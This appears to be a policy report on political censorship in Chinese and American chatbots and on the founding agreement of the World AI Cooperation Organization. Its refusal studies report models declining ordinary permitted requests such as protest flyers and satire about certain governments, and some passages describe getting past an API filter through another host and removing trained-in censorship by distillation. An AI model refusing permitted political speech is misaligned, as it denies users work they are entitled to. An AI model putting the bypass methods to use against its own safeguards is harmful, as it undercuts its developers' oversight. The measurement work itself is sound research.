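An error code or a blank reply usually points to a filter, whereas a polite sentence declining to discuss the matter usually comes from the model, though users cannot always tell the difference. According to Pan and Xu, Ernie Bot answered some prompts with a stock message that suggested changing the topic, and then erased the conversation. K3's suggestion to HRIC sounds similar, so it may well have come from a filter.

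A more reliable method is to send the same request to the same model through different hosts. Ryan and colleagues did this with images for two models. Spörer (2026) did it by accident in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, which tested how well 20 models could read company reports.

| Model and task | Answers through the developer's own service | Answers through another company's service |
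| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 financial questions | None | All 20 |
| Qwen3 VL, politically sensitive images | Under 30% | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese |
| GLM 4.5V, politically sensitive images | None on Party leaders or Uyghur protests, under 30% on five other topics | Nearly all |

In the clearest case, Moonshot's API rejected 20 of Spörer's questions to Kimi as "high risk", but the model answered all of them when he sent them through an intermediary to the same Moonshot system. Eight of the rejected questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Two were about Ralph Lauren, which had told American investors that protests in Hong Kong disrupted its business. Another six were about Nintendo, and it is not apparent why the API rejected them.

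Such refusals are rare in this kind of work. In the final results, the eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 requests (0.08%), although several ran through intermediaries that may have hidden a filter. An accountant in Jakarta would rarely encounter a refusal unless a client did business with Kweichow Moutai.

Running Qwen on an American host does not remove all of its censorship. That copy still refused a fifth of the sensitive images when ASPI asked in Simplified Chinese and about a third in Traditional Chinese. Nearly all of these were explicit refusals rather than error messages, so the behaviour is probably in the model's weights. The omissions ASPI found in Qwen's and GLM's descriptions also came from copies on American servers.

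*R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when run on the researchers' own computer, with no outside service involved. The researchers then gave 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Some difference was inevitable, because the prompts were chosen for R1's refusals, but the gap is so wide that DeepSeek probably added many of the restrictions in the later stages of training.

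The restrictions a user abroad faces depend on how they get the model. If they use Moonshot's own service, they face its filter as well as any limits trained into the model, and Moonshot can change the filter quickly. If a university in Nairobi runs its own copy of K3, it avoids the filter but keeps whatever Moonshot trained into the weights. A copy of GLM 4.5V would refuse almost nothing, though its descriptions might still be slanted. K3 probably has more limits trained into it than GLM 4.5V, judging by the requests that got past Moonshot's block, but a test of a downloaded copy would be much better evidence.

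### What later training can undo

Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, or use its answers to train another model, which is called distillation. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a smaller model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the distilled model answered that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

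This result is encouraging for companies that want to build on Chinese models, but it comes from a single pair of models, and CTGT did not establish why the censorship did not carry over. One possible reason is that the training examples contained little politics, since CTGT designed the new model for financial reasoning. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models, though it does not base them on Chinese models.

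However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Whether this happens probably depends on which answers the new model is trained on and on its earlier training.

Neither result shows how easily someone could remove the limits from a Chinese model itself. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that such a model's political content remains after basic filters are removed, and the Qwen and R1 tests support this claim. The CTGT result suggests that a new product can gain a Chinese model's skills without its political limits. But this takes money and expertise, and most chatbot users will never retrain a model.

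### Training data and ordinary caution

These results may have causes other than a deliberate effort by Chinese developers to censor their models. Decades of censorship have removed many facts about protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet, so models cannot learn those facts from it. Official views also appear in the training data of models from other countries, according to a study in *Nature* reported by Fortune (2026). Developers might also avoid politics out of caution, as many companies do.

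Pan and Xu tested the training-data explanation by comparing models' answers in Chinese and English. If Chinese text were the main cause, every model should do worse in Chinese. Every model did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Newer results slightly weaken this argument against the training-data explanation, because CAISI and CEIAS both found large differences between languages within the same Chinese model. Such differences are compatible with either explanation, though, because a developer could also have deliberately trained stricter behaviour in Chinese, the language of most of its domestic users.

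The place-name experiment by Liu and colleagues is better at ruling out ordinary caution as the reason for refusals. They wrote 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, ranging from writing about a policy to organising a petition or a strike. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government: one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign countries and 28.5% of those about invented places. A model that refused only out of general caution about protests would have refused all three versions at similar rates.

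The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. This resembles the priorities of China's internet censors, who, according to earlier research, care more about collective action than about criticism. The four models still refused 42% of critical requests that involved no organising. In a separate task, three of them correctly labelled 95% of these requests, so confusion between criticism and organising does not fully explain the refusals.

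The experiment does not show more broadly that Chinese models refuse more political requests of every kind. When Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the extra political refusals by Chinese models could easily have been due to chance. These extra refusals disappeared when the researchers left out two of the more permissive American models.

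Changing the place names also cannot show why a model treats China differently. Its training text about petitions in China may have been mostly official, and it could have learned to treat China differently from that text without any instruction from the developer. Open weights do not settle the question either because, as Tech Policy Press points out, only access to the training data can show whether events were absent from it, removed from it or suppressed later.

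The filter on Moonshot's API and the gap between R1 and V3 are difficult to explain by training data alone. Skewed training text cannot make a server return an error message, as the filter does. Both findings suggest that the developers made deliberate choices, but neither shows whether an official asked for a particular refusal or the company guessed what officials wanted.

China's filing system cannot fully explain why Chinese models refuse more requests about China than about foreign democracies. The four American models in the place-name experiment refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies, even though China's regulators do not test or approve those models.

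## Refusals by American models and the question of cause

American models also hold back in a larger test that HRIC itself cites. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models to criticise governments around the world. HRIC's description of the ten as "including models from outside China" is an understatement, since eight are American and the other two are DeepSeek's.

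### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026, four months before the WAICO signing, the Board tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because they actively enforce laws that punish criticism of the authorities. It classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive because they have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

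For each place the researchers picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. They made seven requests about each target:

- a flyer for a protest
- a satirical limerick
- three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target had done a good job, whether it deserved support, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it
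- an argument that violence against the target is justified
- a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

The researchers made each request five times, in English. Of the 14,000 requests across the ten models, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. Software sorted these into refusals and compliance, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. The definition of refusal was broad enough to include a neutral or flattering limerick when the user had asked for satire.

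The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) reports that the rate for China was 45%. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1.

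HRIC reports the two averages but leaves out that the gap disappears for the other requests. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places, and they refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones. The models therefore did refuse more often for restrictive places mainly when asked to write material that a critic could use, rather than avoiding restrictive governments as a subject.

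The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 0% | 30% |
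| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google (US) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI (US) | 0% | 0% |

The Board shortens two of these names to "Claude Sonnet 4" and "DeepSeek-V3". The other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, often refused even for permissive places.

Leaving out DeepSeek barely changes the overall result. By a rough calculation from the Board's figures, the eight American models refused about 16% of the requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones.

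Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast had none of these refusals, so a developer can avoid them. But the two models also refused the fewest requests for violent content, at 72% and 73% respectively, while every other model refused more than 90%. Google's two models behaved very differently, so a single company policy cannot explain both.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and the other five companies compete with Meta. But Meta's model has one of the wider gaps in the table, so favouritism towards Meta seems unlikely.

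The results cover models that were current in March, and several of the companies have since released newer ones. In the July test by Quelle and colleagues, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 wrote posts critical of China more readily than uncontroversial ones. But a short post is an easier request than a protest flyer, so the newer models may still refuse some of the Board's requests.

### Xi, two kings and Taiwan

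The Board's examples show which leaders benefited. The table gives the number of protest flyers that three American models wrote in five attempts:

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump (US) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III (UK) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
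| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini and Llama also refused every flyer against Norodom Sihamoni, the king of Cambodia. Beijing has no obvious interest in protecting the king of Thailand from criticism, so Chinese influence cannot be the whole explanation. The models don't simply follow local law either, since they wrote every flyer against Erdoğan even though Turkey is on the Board's restrictive list.

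Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above Turkey's. On average, the ten models refused 23.5% of the requests about Taiwan and about 11% of those about the other four permissive places. Anthropic's two models accounted for more than half of the Taiwan refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47.5% and 7.5%.

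The Board's figures for the other companies' models need more care, because its table on Taiwan is inconsistent with its text. For example, the table lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the text that model refused nothing. The rows for Google and DeepSeek seem to be swapped, as do the rows for OpenAI's two models. If so, the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2. The mix-up does not affect the averages or the figures for Claude.

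The models may have refused on Taiwan because China's claim to the island makes the whole subject look risky. This is more likely than Chinese propaganda, since the refusals protected Taiwan's government, which Beijing would be happy to see criticised. Some models also tended to favour Taiwan when they gave an opinion: 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers and 49% of Grok 4 Fast's were favourable, which is high for this test. If China's claim does explain the refusals, that would be a kind of Chinese influence, though not one that serves Chinese propaganda.

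### Possible causes

The Board names three possible causes. Models may absorb biases from their training data. Alignment, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, may have side effects. Companies may restrict answers to limit their legal risks, some of which come from government pressure. The Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and alignment the more consistent ones, but it says it cannot determine the cause. Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who led the research, thinks poor checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship, though he still calls the findings a wake-up call in *An Export We Don't Want*.

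As the Board points out, a model's explanation for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real reason. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's *lèse-majesté* laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed that it could not write flyers against any political figure, although it wrote all five against Trump.

Concern for the user's safety probably plays a part. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 133 of 232 answers mentioned risk. For permissive governments, only 18 of 145 did.

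The wording of the flyer request may have encouraged this caution, because it began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. A flyer against Mohammed bin Salman was therefore apparently for use in Saudi Arabia, where it could get someone arrested. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, who want to speak out against China, and Calvert is troubled that the models refused requests sent from Australia. But the flyer request did not mention Australia, and a model normally receives only the text of a request sent through an API. A request for a flyer to hand out in Brisbane would be a fairer test of the Board's worry.

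Caution also explains the American models' refusals better than sympathy does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi, yet only one of its 31 clear opinions on China's leaders and institutions was favourable. Llama 4 Maverick's clear answers on whether a restrictive government deserved support were all no.

By contrast, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's opinions about China's authorities were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. Only 2% of R1's opinions about Turkey's authorities were favourable, so R1 did not simply favour strong leaders. Yet DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick refused the same share of requests for critical material about restrictive places.

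The companies could settle some of these questions but have not so far. None replied immediately when the Associated Press asked about the study. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond. Although the Board has no power over any AI company except Meta, it wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law has shaped an answer.

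### Chinese state media in training data

HRIC takes the Board's results as a sign that models pick up political limits from their training data. The Board treats this as only one possible explanation. A study in *Nature*, which HRIC does not cite, gives it much stronger support than the Board's results do. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media from the web into training data and then looked for its effects in models' answers.

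The researchers began with text that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought. They then searched for overlaps in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. Two documents counted as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied the same source.

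About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking Xinhua and the *People's Daily*.

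OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the companies' models. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably seen state media text in training.

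The next experiment tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. They further trained copies of it, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and general web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

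The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the model was trained on the state's articles last, and models tend to retain recent material best. In a commercial model's training data, those articles are mixed in with a vast amount of other text.

The researchers therefore also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language the question had been in. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. Another AI model, used as the judge, picked the answer to the Chinese question 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had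 asked about Xi and the Communist Party gave the same pattern.

The difference between languages can be subtle. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, a report for the Associated Press, Tang (2026) writes that when ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy, it replied in English that people do not generally consider it one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

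People writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without state control, and the language comparison cannot rule this out. The Llama experiment is better evidence against this explanation, because scripted news shifted the model's answers further in China's favour than ordinary Chinese web pages did. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results. The commercial models they tested are now old, though they report on the study's companion website that they repeated the memorisation and language tests with the newest models available at publication.

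Other governments besides China's have this kind of influence. The researchers asked four American models about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. They asked in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the country's institutions and leaders. Ten of the 37 countries have joined WAICO, including Vietnam, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. A user who asks an American model about Vietnam's leaders in Vietnamese may therefore get an answer shaped by Vietnam's own censorship.

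### Training data or later training

Other researchers put more weight on how developers train a model after its initial training on bulk text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, which the Board cites, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after this later training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

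Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before the later training, but afterwards the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models moved against China. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, and the fourth, Yi 1.5, moved slightly against it. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

This result and the apparently conflicting *Nature* study could both be right, because Bladon and Bent asked about disputes between countries, while Waight and colleagues asked mostly about leaders and political systems. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where Chinese developers probably have the strongest preferences. Their method may miss biases that a model has learned but does not yet express when it has to choose between two options. Bladon and Bent do not claim that any developer set out to favour its own country, since training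 for other purposes could have the same effect.

Research on other biases does not settle the question of cause either. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined more than 780 versions of models at different points in training and found that social biases appear very early and then stay fairly stable. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), however, found that its overall measure of bias rose from 17.8% after the first stage of training to 51.5% after the last.

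Neither explanation fully fits the American refusals. If Chinese state media had biased Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward the Communist Party, the opinions it gave in English should have been more favorable, and Western models should readily write a flyer against Xi if later training biases them against China. Later training may instead teach models to be cautious about dangerous places in general, which would explain more of the pattern, but nobody has tested this directly.

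### Influence without WAICO

These results support HRIC's argument by suggesting that political limits can cross borders. A campaigner in Nairobi who used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have struggled to get a flyer against Xi, although no Kenyan law or Chinese regulator required the refusal. The *Nature* study adds that state media can influence a model even if its developer never deals with the Chinese government. But the results also weaken HRIC's argument, because WAICO cannot have caused them. The Board's tests took place before WAICO existed, and the main experiments in the *Nature* study took place before China proposed it.

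For the same reason, the results weaken the idea that Chinese models and institutions are the particular source of the problem. A country could stay out of WAICO, ban every Chinese model and still get some of the same refusals from American models. HRIC's findings on Kimi K3 also look less distinctive when compared with those for Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote no flyers against Xi and five against Trump.

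Chinese models still seem to favour China more than American ones do. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in Chinese, R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Together with DeepSeek's glowing opinions in the Board's test, this suggests that a ministry choosing between the two would get noticeably more official Chinese messaging from the Chinese model. HRIC's case would be stronger if it relied more on this difference in the models' answers about China and less on their refusals.

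The *Nature* findings also suggest a cheaper way for a government to gain influence than founding an international organisation. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or are fighting AI companies over the use of their articles. A government that wants friendlier answers from foreign chatbots could therefore publish more state media. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had done this on purpose, according to Tang, but they expect governments to try.

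## What WAICO's founding agreement allows

WAICO has only the powers its members give it, and its founding agreement sets broad aims but grants few formal powers. The governing Council can pass a decision with fewer than half of all members voting for it, but members do not appear to have to change their own AI rules as a result. The agreement also seems to offer no specific protection for freedom of expression or privacy.

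Hárs (2026) wrote in *WAICO emerges* on 18 July that invited governments had seen the agreement's text but the public had not, which may be why HRIC's July report does not discuss it. By August, SESEC was citing a copy from the Digital Watch Observatory, a website that tracks digital policy. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has analysed nine of the agreement's articles, which cover WAICO's purposes, functions, organs, voting, funding and membership.

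### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop "human-centric" AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and jointly address AI's risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI".

Some of the agreement's wording sounds like human-rights language but probably means something else. The "non-discriminatory environment" is for developing AI, so the phrase most naturally means that no country should be shut out of the technology. It does not obviously cover an algorithm that discriminates against women applying for loans. A "human-centric" approach gives individuals no right they could enforce in court.

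Magliveras mentions no definition of "safe" in the agreement, so a Chinese official could present China's content security rules as a contribution to safe AI under Article 2. A Brazilian official could reply that political censorship has nothing to do with safety. The agreement does not seem to settle which of them is right, so HRIC's worry is at least compatible with the text.

Article 3 turns the purposes into six functions:

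- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- cooperating on training and other capacity building
- aligning and coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, building consensus on policy, and sharing good practice
- cooperating on research and an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
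- cooperating with other international organisations

The function that matters most for HRIC's argument is the alignment of governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras does not report that the relevant article of the agreement names any country's rules as the model. Members could use this function to agree on a common format for test results, which would be harmless, or on a list of answers that a chatbot should not give. The same article also includes promoting interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, which is all that many technical standards do.

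Hárs calls WAICO the first international organisation created to regulate AI, but "align" and "coordinate" are weaker verbs than "regulate". A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, called for a stronger WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Magliveras describes no monitoring power in the signed agreement.

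Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. This excludes weapons but does much less to protect human rights, because chatbot censorship is civilian and police surveillance usually is too.

### The Council and its members

WAICO has only two organs, a Council that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so the agreement does not reserve the post for China. Magliveras notes that the agreement gives no details of the chairperson's powers, which he expects the Council to set out in its rules of procedure.

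Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, so a government's treatment of journalists or protesters does not formally bar it from joining. The Council must still approve each application. Taiwan would have almost no chance of admission, because China does not regard it as a state.

The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. According to SESEC, observer status is open to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. That would exclude companies and non-governmental organisations, including HRIC. The Council might still invite campaigners to a working group as outside experts, but they would have no right to attend. HRIC would find it very hard to accept an invitation to Shanghai, given China's ban on dealing with it.

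### How a vote would work

Article 7 requires two-thirds of all members to attend a plenary session before the Council can decide anything. The Council is supposed to decide by consensus, but if that "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for large countries, so China would apparently have one vote, the same as Dominica.

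The table applies these rules to different numbers of members. The smallest valid session is one that only just meets the attendance requirement.

| Members | Attendance at the smallest valid session | Votes needed to pass a decision there | Votes against needed to block a decision if every member votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 13 |

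With 29 members, 14 votes are needed. Magliveras gives the number as 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds.

If all 38 founding members ratified, 18 of them (47%) could pass a decision at a thinly attended session. The number could be lower still if WAICO, like the UN General Assembly, did not count members who abstain as voting. With 26 members present and 11 abstaining, a decision could then pass by ten votes to five.

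China could not pass a proposal alone, but a small group of democracies would also need other members' support to block one. If every member voted, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa would need ten more votes to block a proposal, or six more at a session of 26. They could also try to persuade ten others to stay away with them, because the remaining 25 members would be too few for a valid session. These counts matter only if the attempt at consensus has failed. Many international bodies rarely vote, and a government that objected early might get a proposal changed or dropped before a vote.

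### The first three ratifications

The 38 founding members will not all have a vote at the start. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and a state that has signed but not ratified is not yet a full member.

China has already ratified the agreement, so two more ratifications would be enough. In the text *Beijing Daily* published, China's decision is a single sentence with no reservation, so it does not exempt China from any article.

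In August, SESEC reported that members had not yet settled WAICO's leadership and governance. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would push to get WAICO working, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua.

The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras worries about what happens if few other states join. He points out that with three members, two would be enough for a valid session, and a single vote could carry a decision. This would require the other member to abstain, since one vote out of two is not two-thirds. If all three voted, any two could outvote the third, even if it was China.

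WAICO seems unlikely to stay that small, since nine states signed up in the months after the ceremony. The order of ratification could still matter, because the first members would adopt the rules of procedure and financial regulations and elect the first chairperson, unless they chose to wait for the others. If Kenya ratified two years later, it might have to accept rules it had no part in writing or find enough votes to change them.

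### Whether decisions would bind a member

Magliveras thinks WAICO could make binding rules on AI without a new treaty, in the form of "legally binding principles and guidelines", but he does not identify an article that gives the Council this power. Under international law, an organisation has only the powers its members have given it, expressly or by implication. Governments that want a body's decisions to bind them usually say so explicitly. In Article 25 of the UN Charter, for example, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

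According to SESEC's account of the agreement, the Secretariat implements the Council's decisions. The account mentions no similar duty for members, so WAICO's technical standards and governance rules would probably be recommendations.

Suppose the Council adopted a common test for chatbots that included the Chinese category of harm to the national image, and Kenya voted against it. Kenya would apparently have no legal duty to use the test. If the Kenyan government used it anyway to make companies block criticism, Kenya's duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would still apply. Kenyans could also challenge the government in their own courts, because Kenya's constitution protects freedom of expression.

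Decisions about WAICO's own affairs are different, because members must pay the annual contributions the Council sets. A member can leave under Article 17, but it must give at least a year's written notice and still owes any unpaid contributions. A government that strongly disliked a new standard would probably find it easier to ignore it than to leave.

### Who pays

The Council will base contributions on members' classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling, but poorer members would presumably pay much less than China.

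Article 9 also allows WAICO to take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, so a Chinese AI company could fund a training course or a project on standards. WAICO may earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

Such gifts need the Council's approval and must not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes or functions. This restriction would rule out a donation made on condition that WAICO ignored poor countries, but it would do little to stop a donor from paying for work on aligning rules and choosing the experts, because that work is one of WAICO's functions. Magliveras does not mention any duty to publish donors' names, although the Council could add one to the financial regulations.

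### Human rights, sovereignty and the UN Charter

By Magliveras's account, none of the nine articles he analyses contains a clause on human rights, freedom of expression or privacy. He also describes no right for individuals to complain and no body to hear them. The accounts by SESEC and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs do not add any of these. One of the other articles could mention rights in passing, but a complaints procedure would probably appear in at least one of the three accounts. Hárs found that none of the officials' launch statements he saw discussed human rights, unless the safe use of AI counts.

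The founding treaties of technical organisations often do not mention human rights, and members still have their duties under other treaties. The omission matters more for WAICO than it would for a postal organisation, because rules for chatbots can determine what people are able to read and write.

According to SESEC, WAICO upholds the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms for everyone. This indirect reference is the closest WAICO comes to a commitment on rights. A member could cite it to oppose a WAICO standard that treated peaceful criticism as a danger. But the Charter does not define those freedoms, and the members SESEC lists all belong to the UN already, so the reference adds little to their existing commitments.

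The Charter's principles also include the sovereign equality of states and a ban on UN intervention in essentially domestic matters. China often relies on these principles when other governments criticise its human-rights record. WAICO's agreement reinforces them by including respect for national sovereignty. In a discussion published by CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19 argues that China's version of cyber sovereignty leaves digital governance practically free of human-rights law.

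The word "sovereignty" does not by itself free members from human-rights obligations, because states use their sovereignty to join human-rights treaties and remain bound by them. Sovereignty also lets a member reject China's content rules, but it does not protect a Kenyan whose own government wants to copy them.

The agreement also refers to the diversity of civilisations, though the phrase does not appear to require members to do anything specific. It could mean that AI should work in languages such as Swahili and respect local customs. A government could also use it to argue that free speech is a Western value. China and 170 other states rejected the strongest version of that argument in the Vienna Declaration of 1993. The declaration accepts that cultural differences matter but requires states to protect all human rights, whatever their political and cultural systems.

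### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mainly sets out duties, whereas WAICO's agreement mainly creates an organisation. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

| Subject | WAICO's agreement, as Magliveras and SESEC describe it | Council of Europe's convention |
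| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights | A general reference to the UN Charter | Parties must keep AI activities consistent with their human-rights obligations |
| Expression | No specific protection | Parties must seek to protect access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely |
| Privacy | No specific protection | Parties must protect privacy and personal data |
| Complaints | No procedure | Parties must provide effective remedies and a way to complain to an authority |
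| Civil society | Observer status only for states and intergovernmental organisations | Parties must seek public discussion and multistakeholder consultation on important questions, as appropriate |
| Checks on members | No monitoring | Parties must report regularly to one another |
| Access to AI | Training, technical cooperation and a platform for matching supply with demand | Mostly exchange of information |

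The convention has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international human-rights law. A government would therefore have some room to call political criticism a security threat, but doing so would not release it from its existing duties on free expression.

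The rules are also looser for companies than for public authorities. A party may apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The EU did so when it ratified, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention would not necessarily forbid a company from choosing on its own to make a chatbot refuse questions about 4 June 1989, but a government that ordered the refusal would find it much harder to justify.

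The convention does little, however, for a government short of computing power and trained engineers, which WAICO promises to help.

The Council of Europe announced the EU's ratification of the convention on 15 May 2026, so Magliveras's statement that nobody has ratified it is out of date. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. At the end of June, Overheid.nl still listed no date for the convention to take effect for the EU. WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications, from any parties, and could easily take effect first.

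A country can join both WAICO and the European convention. Georgia signed the convention in September 2024 and WAICO's agreement in July 2026, though as of June the Dutch database did not show that Georgia had ratified the convention. If Georgia ratified both, it could take part in WAICO's training and technical work and would still be bound by the convention's duties on privacy, public debate and complaints.

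## How WAICO could spread China's approach, and the replies

WAICO probably cannot order its members to change their AI rules, so its critics expect its influence to be slow and informal. Michael Caster, who heads the Global China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes this case in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short expert comments. He argues that institutions matter because they convene governments, train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards, which gradually shapes what people accept as international best practice. WAICO could have this effect without replacing any existing forum if officials got used to China's approach in Shanghai and then promoted it in more influential forums.

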